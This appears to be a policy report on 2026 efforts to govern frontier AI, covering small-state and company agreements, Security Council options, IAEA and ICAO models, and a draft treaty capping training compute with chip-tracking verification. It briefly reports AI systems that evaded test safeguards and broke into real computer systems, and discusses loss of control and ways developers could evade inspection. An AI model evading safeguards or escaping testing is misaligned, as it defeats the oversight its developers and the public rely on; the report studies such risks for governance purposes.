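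These demands are compatible with limits on advanced AI if the limits apply only to the largest training projects. Developing countries want more chips and supporters of limits often want fewer, but a hospital in Lusaka that uses AI to read scans needs far less computing power than it takes to train the next leading model. Governments would have to put that distinction in the text, because countries that have just begun to get access to AI will suspect that any limit is a way of keeping them behind.

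Safety can also be a local concern in poorer countries. The Panel found that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little online text, and that protections designed elsewhere may miss local frauds, such as a mobile-money scam in East Africa. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to digital incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Mottley told the summit that a country can't protect its people if it can't understand or regulate AI systems. A proposal that offered testing centres and response teams alongside limits on the most dangerous systems would address both concerns.

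Winning over these governments could turn 79 votes into a large majority, and their markets would give that majority some commercial weight, but it would not bring in the United States. It is also unclear how much these countries' citizens care about AI. Surveys of African opinion on it hardly exist, and the diplomats who voted in November were following instructions from capitals where few people had campaigned on the issue.

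Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework from January 2027. He intends to advise the new secretary-general to give special attention to the control of AI. The new secretary-general can convene governments and speak to the public, as Guterres did, but will owe the job partly to the United States and China, since any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate.

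## Agreements on AI among smaller groups of states

Small groups of governments and companies made four agreements on advanced AI between September and November 2026. The groups worked much faster than UN bodies usually do, but none of the agreements is legally binding or limits how capable an AI system may become. Officials and executives did nearly all the work, and there is little sign that voters pressed them to act.

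### The Norwegian and Finnish call

On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the first signatories as the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Turkey, Kenya and South Africa. News reports in November gave a total of 32 states and the Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch.

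The signatories want companies to test their models before release, under mandatory rules, and to give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make expertise available in every region. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

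These requests commit the signatories to very little. A test is mandatory only if a government requires it, and the leaders promised no new laws of their own and did not set the capability thresholds. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that António Guterres welcomed the call on the day of its launch. However, he has no power to create the institution.

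The text mentions AI systems that recently evaded test safeguards and got into real computer systems, so it was probably finished within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that the initiative was a response to concerns from people at AI companies. The alarm thus passed through the elite channel, directly from insiders to prime ministers rather than through voters.

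The follow-up has been slower. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting in late October, according to *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, a report in the Romanian outlet Cotidianul. Afterwards the organisers announced that experts from interested countries would study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms.

### The Paris Call

At the G7 summit in Évian in June, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed a platform for "a few democracies" to agree on common standards for advanced AI by September, according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*.

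Macron had an immediate reason to want one, because a few days earlier the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had taken them offline to comply. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that Macron called the ban "strictly nationalist" and urged the United States to share its best AI with other democracies while keeping it from authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was also there, asked for an international forum to set testing standards.

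The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron presented on 9 November after a video meeting of about 50 people. Six states signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Four research and policy groups also signed. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories. Bahrain is not a democracy, so Macron had evidently relaxed his June criterion.

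Every one of the six states except France had already signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. What Paris added was the companies, and their promises are more specific than anything the governments offered. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) sets them out:

- Developers will publish the capabilities, limits and known risks of their systems.
- They will let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems.
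- They will build in ways to shut the systems down, and strengthen their internal oversight.

All the signatories also promised a common testing framework that covers cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They will put the non-sensitive results in a public repository and improve the reporting of serious incidents. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistle-blowers, and they promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

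Outsiders could easily check whether the repository exists and whether it contains a company's results. But the most important results, such as those on biological weapons, are also the most likely to be treated as sensitive and kept private.

Companies that sign the Paris Call also face no penalty for breaking their word. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power. Google and Meta have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and neither have the American and Chinese governments.

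Governments could enforce these promises by making them a condition of selling AI in their markets. France would need the European Union to do this, because the EU makes the rules for its single market. However, the attendance list included no EU representative, according to the German wire report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that even a friendly government might resist a single standard.

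### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to talk about AI and warn each other of serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, worked on the idea in New York the weekend before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. One purpose is to keep either country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack.

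*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official accounts, which are nearly identical. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The Chinese government wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The channel is for today's systems as well as any future superintelligence.

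Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had explained a week later who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

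A telephone line for reporting AI incidents between the United States and China would be easier to set up than the reporting rules it depends on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other. OpenAI took days to connect its own tests with the break-in at Hugging Face, so a government that depends on voluntary reports could easily warn its rival too late. Neither government can check that the other reports everything, and one might keep quiet about an accident that revealed how advanced its systems were.

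Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said that both leaders want regulations (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). Neither government appears to have published the results of a separate session of the dialogue.

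The Shenzhen understanding came in the same week that 128 governments in Geneva could agree only to two more years of talks about autonomous weapons. It is much looser than what campaigners wanted from those talks. In the same interview, Bessent described it as a rule that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. A general could comply by ordering an attack and letting thousands of drones choose their own targets.

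The two countries have also kept competing. Four days before Bessent spoke, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Public pressure is hard to find on either side. Bessent credited Trump with ordering the dialogue, and China's leaders face no national election.

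### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) explains. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as mainly self-regulation.

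This agreement came 17 days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay on pacing AI, and about two weeks after Trump rejected new guardrails. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and most Americans wanted the government to do more about AI, so the White House may have had voters in mind. Public pressure is a more plausible cause of this agreement than of the other three. But the executives who signed it had been asking for something similar, and their requests would explain the timing just as well.

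The accord matters abroad because people around the world use these companies' products. If an auditor made OpenAI fix a dangerous model, users in Brazil would be safer too. But Brazilians would have no say in the auditor's standards, and if the reports stayed private, their government couldn't tell whether OpenAI had fixed anything. Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call, perhaps because they find promises to their own president more acceptable than promises to foreign governments.

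The June order against foreign users shows how much more the US government can do when it chooses to. Anthropic considered the order unjustified but complied.

### How the speed compares

| Agreement | Who agreed at first | Time taken | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 20 states and the European Commission | About ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in | None yet; the call proposes an institution |
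| Paris Call | Six states, ten companies, four research and policy groups | Under five months from Macron's proposal | Independent evaluations; public repository of some results |
| US-China channel | Two states | About a week from the New York talks to the announcement | None announced |
| White House accord | The US president and six companies | 17 days after Amodei's essay | External auditors |

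UN members took 11 months after adopting the Global Digital Compact to pass a resolution creating the Scientific Panel, and the Panel took another ten to produce its first report. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years and still have no treaty.

However, this comparison makes the small groups look better than they should, because it compares their announcements with working institutions. The Panel has members, rules and a published report. The common testing framework promised in Paris and the staff for the US-China channel may or may not exist by next year.

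States can also act quickly without limiting the number of participants. In 2001 the Security Council took 17 days to issue a binding order against terrorist financing, but its five permanent members agreed on it. They disagree on AI, and leaving out the other 188 countries would not settle the disagreement between the United States and China.

### Whether small groups should go first

The case for starting small is strongest for those two countries, which have most of the world's AI computing power. An agreement between them could cover most of the danger while needing approval from only two governments, and other countries could join once the rules had been tried out. A small group of other states has much less to regulate. The Paris signatories partly made up for this by signing up American companies directly, which works only as long as the companies choose to cooperate.

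Democracies could also agree among themselves first, as Macron suggested in June, and make their standards attractive or profitable enough for others to adopt. But he wanted the group partly to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments, and China is very unlikely to join a group meant to hold it back. According to Tom's Hardware, China already suspects that American proposals to slow AI down are meant to hamper its own developers.

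Poorer countries instead object that they would receive finished rules they had no part in writing. At the UN in November, 79 governments backed a text against the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. The Norwegian and Finnish call addresses this objection better than the Paris Call. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed it at the start, and the call promises not to widen the gap in access and leaves the creation of an institution to UN members as a whole.

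History suggests that excluded states may accept and keep such rules if they get something in return. China and India joined the ozone treaty late and largely kept to it, but only after richer countries had offered them money and a say in how it was spent. Latecomers to an AI agreement would probably want something comparable, and access to the best models and chips is the obvious offer. Even France, a rich ally, appealed for that access in June.

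The United States, by contrast, has so far preferred small groups that protect AI technology to those that would restrain it. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, to protect sensitive AI technology and supply chains, as The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reports. Washington is clearly willing to join small groups, but one formed to protect chips would find it awkward to offer them as a reward for joining.

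Some critics think even a small group is a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Norwegian and Finnish call because negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years while the companies carry on. He argued that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. This would need no treaty, but prosecutors could punish only what is already illegal, and training a more capable model generally isn't.

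## Designs for international institutions that could limit advanced AI

The UN Security Council could, within days, order every country to restrict AI, and inspectors could use existing methods to check that the largest data centres comply with limits. Neither will happen unless the United States and China agree. Even if they did, putting inspectors in place under a treaty would probably take more than a year, and small hidden clusters of chips would still be hard to find.

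### Five forms compared

Governments could choose one of five forms of institution or combine several.

| Form | Speed | Coverage | Binding force | Verification | Public support needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | Days to months | All UN members | Binding at once | Mostly reports by governments on themselves | Little to adopt it; more when parliaments must pass laws |
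| Framework convention with protocols | A year or more for the first text, longer for limits | Potentially nearly all states | Weak until protocols follow | Added later | Little at first; more as limits become costly |
| Inspection agency like the atomic energy agency | Several years | Nearly all states, through separate agreements | Binding on states that accept inspection | Strong at declared sites | Moderate, since foreigners enter sensitive sites |
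| Standards body like the aviation agency | Months for a provisional body, years for good standards | Nearly all states | States can opt out of a standard | Audits of national regulators | Little |
| Treaty among the states that control compute | Over a year if they already agree | Few states at first | Binding on members; trade limits press others to join | Potentially the strongest | The most, since it costs powerful companies money for years |

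A framework convention would be the easiest to start, but binding limits may never follow. They followed the ozone convention, but the 1992 climate convention has never led to binding limits on all the largest emitters. Governments could sign an AI convention to show worried voters that they had acted, then let the talks on limits stall.

### Worldwide orders from the Security Council

The UN Security Council moved quickly after the attacks of September 2001 partly because it could skip ratification, often the slowest step in making a treaty. The General Assembly had adopted a convention against terrorist financing in December 1999, but it needed 22 ratifications to enter into force and had only four by the time of the attacks. *Security Council Resolution 1373* (2001), adopted 17 days after the attacks, made many of the same duties binding on every country at once. It also gave governments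 90 days to report what they had done, according to UN News' *Security Council unanimously adopts wide-ranging measures to combat terrorism* (2001).

Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, argues that Resolution 1373 was new because it created general obligations not tied to a specific territory or conflict. Before that, the Council had used its binding powers on particular conflicts, for example by imposing sanctions on one country.

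The Council did this again with Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush asked it to act. The resolution requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from "non-state actors", which can include companies as well as terrorist groups, and to control exports of related materials.

Every UN member had filed at least one report under Resolution 1373 by 2003. More countries also joined the existing treaties against terrorism, according to *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1373 (2001)*, a short UN summary. Reporting on Resolution 1540 was slower, and 17 of the 193 members still hadn't filed a first report by 2016. But these reports show only what governments claim to have done, and many poorer countries lacked the trained customs officers to enforce their new laws. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism,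 so governments could use the laws they passed under it against political opponents.

The Washington Institute, an American think tank, noted at the time that the Council can punish disobedient countries with anything from trade restrictions to military force. But it seems the Council has never punished a country merely for failing to pass these laws.

Critics call the two resolutions legislation without consent. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) quotes Costa Rica's representative as saying that the Council had, for the first time in history, made law for the rest of the international community. Fifteen governments had decided for about 175 others, whose parliaments had no chance to refuse. India said in 2004 that it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament. IILJ's *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2006) points out that governments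 can ignore the Council if it stretches its powers too far. The legal scholar Sijie Wang denies that the Council has any power to legislate and notes that it has largely avoided such resolutions in the past decade.

Resolution 1540 would be a good model for AI in one respect, because private companies build most of the systems governments worry about. The Council could order every country to register large clusters of AI chips, license the biggest training projects and report serious accidents. But the permanent members accepted both earlier resolutions because they mainly targeted terrorists and smugglers, while an AI resolution would restrict some of the most valuable companies in the United States and China.

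The Council could still be very useful once those two governments had reached an agreement. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and China, to limit its nuclear programme, and the Council endorsed the deal six days later. The Council could extend an American and Chinese agreement on AI to other countries almost as quickly, though those countries would again have good reason to complain that nobody had consulted them.

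### The atomic energy and aviation agencies as models

Politicians who want an international body for AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Governments declare their material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. The agency also uses cameras, satellite images and environmental samples, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes.

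The IAEA is much better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s while the country ran a hidden weapons programme. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it. North Korea refused a special inspection, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report such a country to the Security Council but can't punish it.

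Most IAEA inspections take place in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited checks. An AI agency would mainly have to inspect the two most powerful countries, because they have the data centres that matter most. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a less intrusive version, in which inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. This might reassure a government that fears spies, provided that the remote monitoring was reliable enough.

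The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a gentler model. Its council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and a country that can't follow one must tell the organisation how its own rules differ. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) credits ICAO with replacing a patchwork of national rules and contributing to a dramatic fall in accident rates. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies.

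Countries have a strong reason to follow the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), because other countries can keep their airlines out. Since the 1990s the United States has assessed foreign aviation authorities against these standards, and it bars airlines from starting new US routes if their country's authority fails. Governments could likewise refuse to admit AI systems that had not passed common safety tests, and few politicians would lose votes by asking for such tests.

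Aviation standards rest on decades of flights and crash investigations, and AI developers have no comparable body of evidence. A plane crash also usually does most harm to the airline's own passengers and crew. And aviation standards don't forbid anyone to build a more capable aircraft. A standards body could make ordinary AI products safer, but it would be poorly suited to preventing superintelligence.

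### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Researchers have also written complete treaties for that purpose. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction, produced a more detailed draft. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe how a prohibition like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence could work in practice. They would keep it in place until experts knew how to build superintelligence safely, which they think might take decades.

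The draft limits the amount of computing used in training, because nobody can reliably predict what a new AI system will be able to do. It measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Developers could use up to 10²² FLOP without seeking approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The limit for further training of existing systems would be lower, at 10²³.

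These are strict limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one that large. Three other proposals would set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Existential Risk Observatory's comparison of eight proposals.

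To enforce the limits, governments would first have to account for the chips. Under the draft treaty, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would submit a register with the location, type and, where available, serial number of the chips in those clusters. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of the chips. Companies could still own their chips and run existing AI systems on them.

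An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. A technical body under the Council would monitor chips and review training projects. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten the limits alone, but only for 30 days unless the Council agreed to an extension.

The technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considered safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Research on a particular use, such as finding new drugs, would remain legal, but research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train would be banned unless the technical body allowed it under supervision. Military and intelligence data centres could have less intrusive checks.

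Penalties would start with closer monitoring, the surrender of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, members could attack the violator's computers or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never joined. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

The threat of force is the draft's weakest part legally. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and few lawyers would call training an AI system an armed attack. Treaty members could promise not to retaliate against one another, but they couldn't waive the rights of a country that hasn't joined.

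The rule on surprise inspections is easier to fix. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has approved the visit by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own suspected sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of its own council vote to stop it. But countries in the convention have apparently never used that procedure, probably because accusing another government of cheating is a serious step.

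### How inspectors could check the limits

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, any treaty of this kind requires inspectors to track newly made chips, make sure nobody uses registered chips for banned training, and find undeclared chips.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could count the chips at the factory and track them to a data centre. They would also have to work in China's own chip factories.

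Inspectors can already visit data centres to check registered chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but visits take a lot of labour and can't show what happens between them. Permanent cameras and sensors could fill some of the gaps. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and about 23,000 seals worldwide. It also compares buildings with their plans, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar check for hidden rooms full of chips.

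Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Companies could report every large job, and inspectors could repeat some of the work to check whether the results matched. They could also question implausible reports, such as an AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Training usually requires much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished AI system) does, so slower cables could permit inference while making large-scale training impractical.

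Developers might get around these checks by disguising training as permitted work, a problem that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares to the tricks people use to get past AI safety filters. They are also learning to spread training over many smaller clusters with slower connections. Chips that could securely report their own use would help, but Scher and colleagues expect the best versions to take two to five more years to develop. Until then, physical access can often substitute for missing technology, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). If inspectors still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, the MIRI draft would require the cluster's owner to switch it off.

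Undeclared chips are the hardest problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. The MIRI team estimates that smugglers may have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

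Satellites can help find the larger data centres. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power for 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Below that size, a data centre's cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's.

The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to exceed a limit. The times for 10²⁴ FLOP come from the MIRI team, and those for 10²⁷ are a thousand times longer.

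| Hidden cluster | How easy it is to spot | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Difficult to conceal | Under 3 hours | About 4 months |
| 10,000 H100s | Usually visible unless someone hides it | 1.2 days | About 3 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Looks like an ordinary commercial building | 12 days | About 32 years |
| 100 H100s | Fits in a 12-metre container | 117 days | About 320 years |

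Inspectors could enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP reasonably well by finding large sites, because a cluster small enough to avoid detection by satellite would take years to exceed the limit. Exceeding a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 1,000 chips and less than two weeks. Enforcing the lower limit would depend on sales records, spies and whistle-blowers, and foreign inspectors would have to trust local police to search for small clusters. Negotiators would have to decide whether the extra safety of the lower limit was worth the greater risk of missing a violation. The lower limit would also require more public tolerance, because inspectors would have to visit universities and small companies.

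### How long it would take

Past agreements show how widely the time from a political decision to a working inspectorate can vary.

| Agreement | From decision to text | From text to entry into force | Start of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 3 months, September to December 1944 | 28 months | No inspections at first; a provisional organisation worked from mid-1945 |
| IAEA | 34 months, December 1953 to October 1956 | 9 months | About 5 years later |
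| INF Treaty | 9 months, February to December 1987 | 6 months | 1 month later |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | 9 years, 1982 to 1991 | 3 years and 4 months | About 3 months later |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 9 years, 1984 to 1993 | 4 years and 3 months | About 1 month later |

The INF Treaty is the best precedent for an AI treaty because it involved two rival powers and intrusive inspections. If the United States and China decided in January 2027 to negotiate and kept to the INF Treaty's pace, they would have a text in October 2027, a treaty in force in April 2028 and inspectors at work in May. Under the MIRI draft, the registers would be due in August 2028. Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to monitor the largest clusters from the first day and those above 100 H100s after 100 days. They allow two years for the smallest clusters, until spring 2030. At the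 pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty would not enter into force until 2040.

Sixteen months is optimistic even for willing governments. That count starts in February 1987, when Gorbachev agreed to a separate deal on these missiles, but the INF negotiators had been meeting on and off since 1981 and knew exactly which missiles they were counting. AI negotiators would start with much less. The US Senate approved the INF treaty by 93 votes to 5, and approval would be much harder to win for an AI treaty that companies and one of the main US parties opposed. Events can also interfere, as when the Soviet Union collapsed five months after its leader signed START I.

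Governments can save time by preparing before they have a treaty. Chemical weapons inspectors could start work within weeks of their treaty taking effect because a preparatory commission had spent four years hiring and training them. The founders of ICAO set up a provisional organisation instead of waiting more than two years for ratifications. For AI, the United States and China could start now by exchanging lists of their largest data centres and trying out inspections at a few of them. MIRI's plan includes early steps like these, and they would need much less public support than a ban.

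### Objections and replies

Many people would worry about giving two governments so much power over a technology that everyone uses. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty without asking its other members. Governments could also misuse their power to watch researchers and control chips. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a private company builds superintelligence first, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling it. They suggest narrow powers, openness and shared control as safeguards. This argument supports some public authority over superintelligence, but it doesn't justify denying Brazil or Nigeria a vote. Negotiators could give developing countries a veto as a group, as the ozone treaty does, though every extra vote could slow urgent changes.

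Poorer countries might also lose the benefits of better AI, including medicines not yet discovered. The MIRI team answers that people could keep today's systems, developers could still build specialised medical AI, and members could buy chips from one another in sales that would normally be approved. The Executive Council's members would pay the regular budget. But both the United States and China would have to consent to any purchase of chipmaking machines, so other countries might never develop a chip industry of their own. A Kenyan university that wanted to train a fairly large model in Swahili could also need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Automatic approval for such projects would easily remove one grievance, and a fund for computing would remove another.

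Cheating is one of governments' main worries, since a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain a lead that no sanction could undo. Supporters of a treaty reply that a secret project would have to avoid several kinds of detection at once and keep all its staff quiet. The MIRI draft offers asylum to whistle-blowers and their families, which would help people who got abroad but not a Chinese engineer who couldn't leave. Koopmanschap and Barten say they have not worked out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what response would be strong enough to deter violations.

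The most serious technical objection is that better methods keep reducing the computing power a given AI system requires. Scher and colleagues use one estimate that the amount falls to about a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take only 10²⁴ FLOP a little over six years from now. To give the same protection, the draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip within three years, and inspectors could hardly visit everyone who owned one.

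The MIRI team would slow this by restricting the research itself. It estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Inspectors could also look for new methods in the code of approved training projects. Scientists would understandably resent these restrictions, and a small group with an idea and ordinary computers could escape notice. Even a partial ban might help, though, because most researchers prefer legal jobs and need to publish or raise money.

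AI systems that do research are harder to control this way. When the MIRI team wrote its draft, existing systems did not seem able to speed up AI development much, so it concentrated on stopping new training and let companies keep running the systems they had. But the UN's Scientific Panel found that AI agents can already outperform researchers on short tasks. If they can also find better training methods, inspectors will have to monitor how people use existing AI. Scher and colleagues warn that this would be far more intrusive than checking for new training and would affect many more people.
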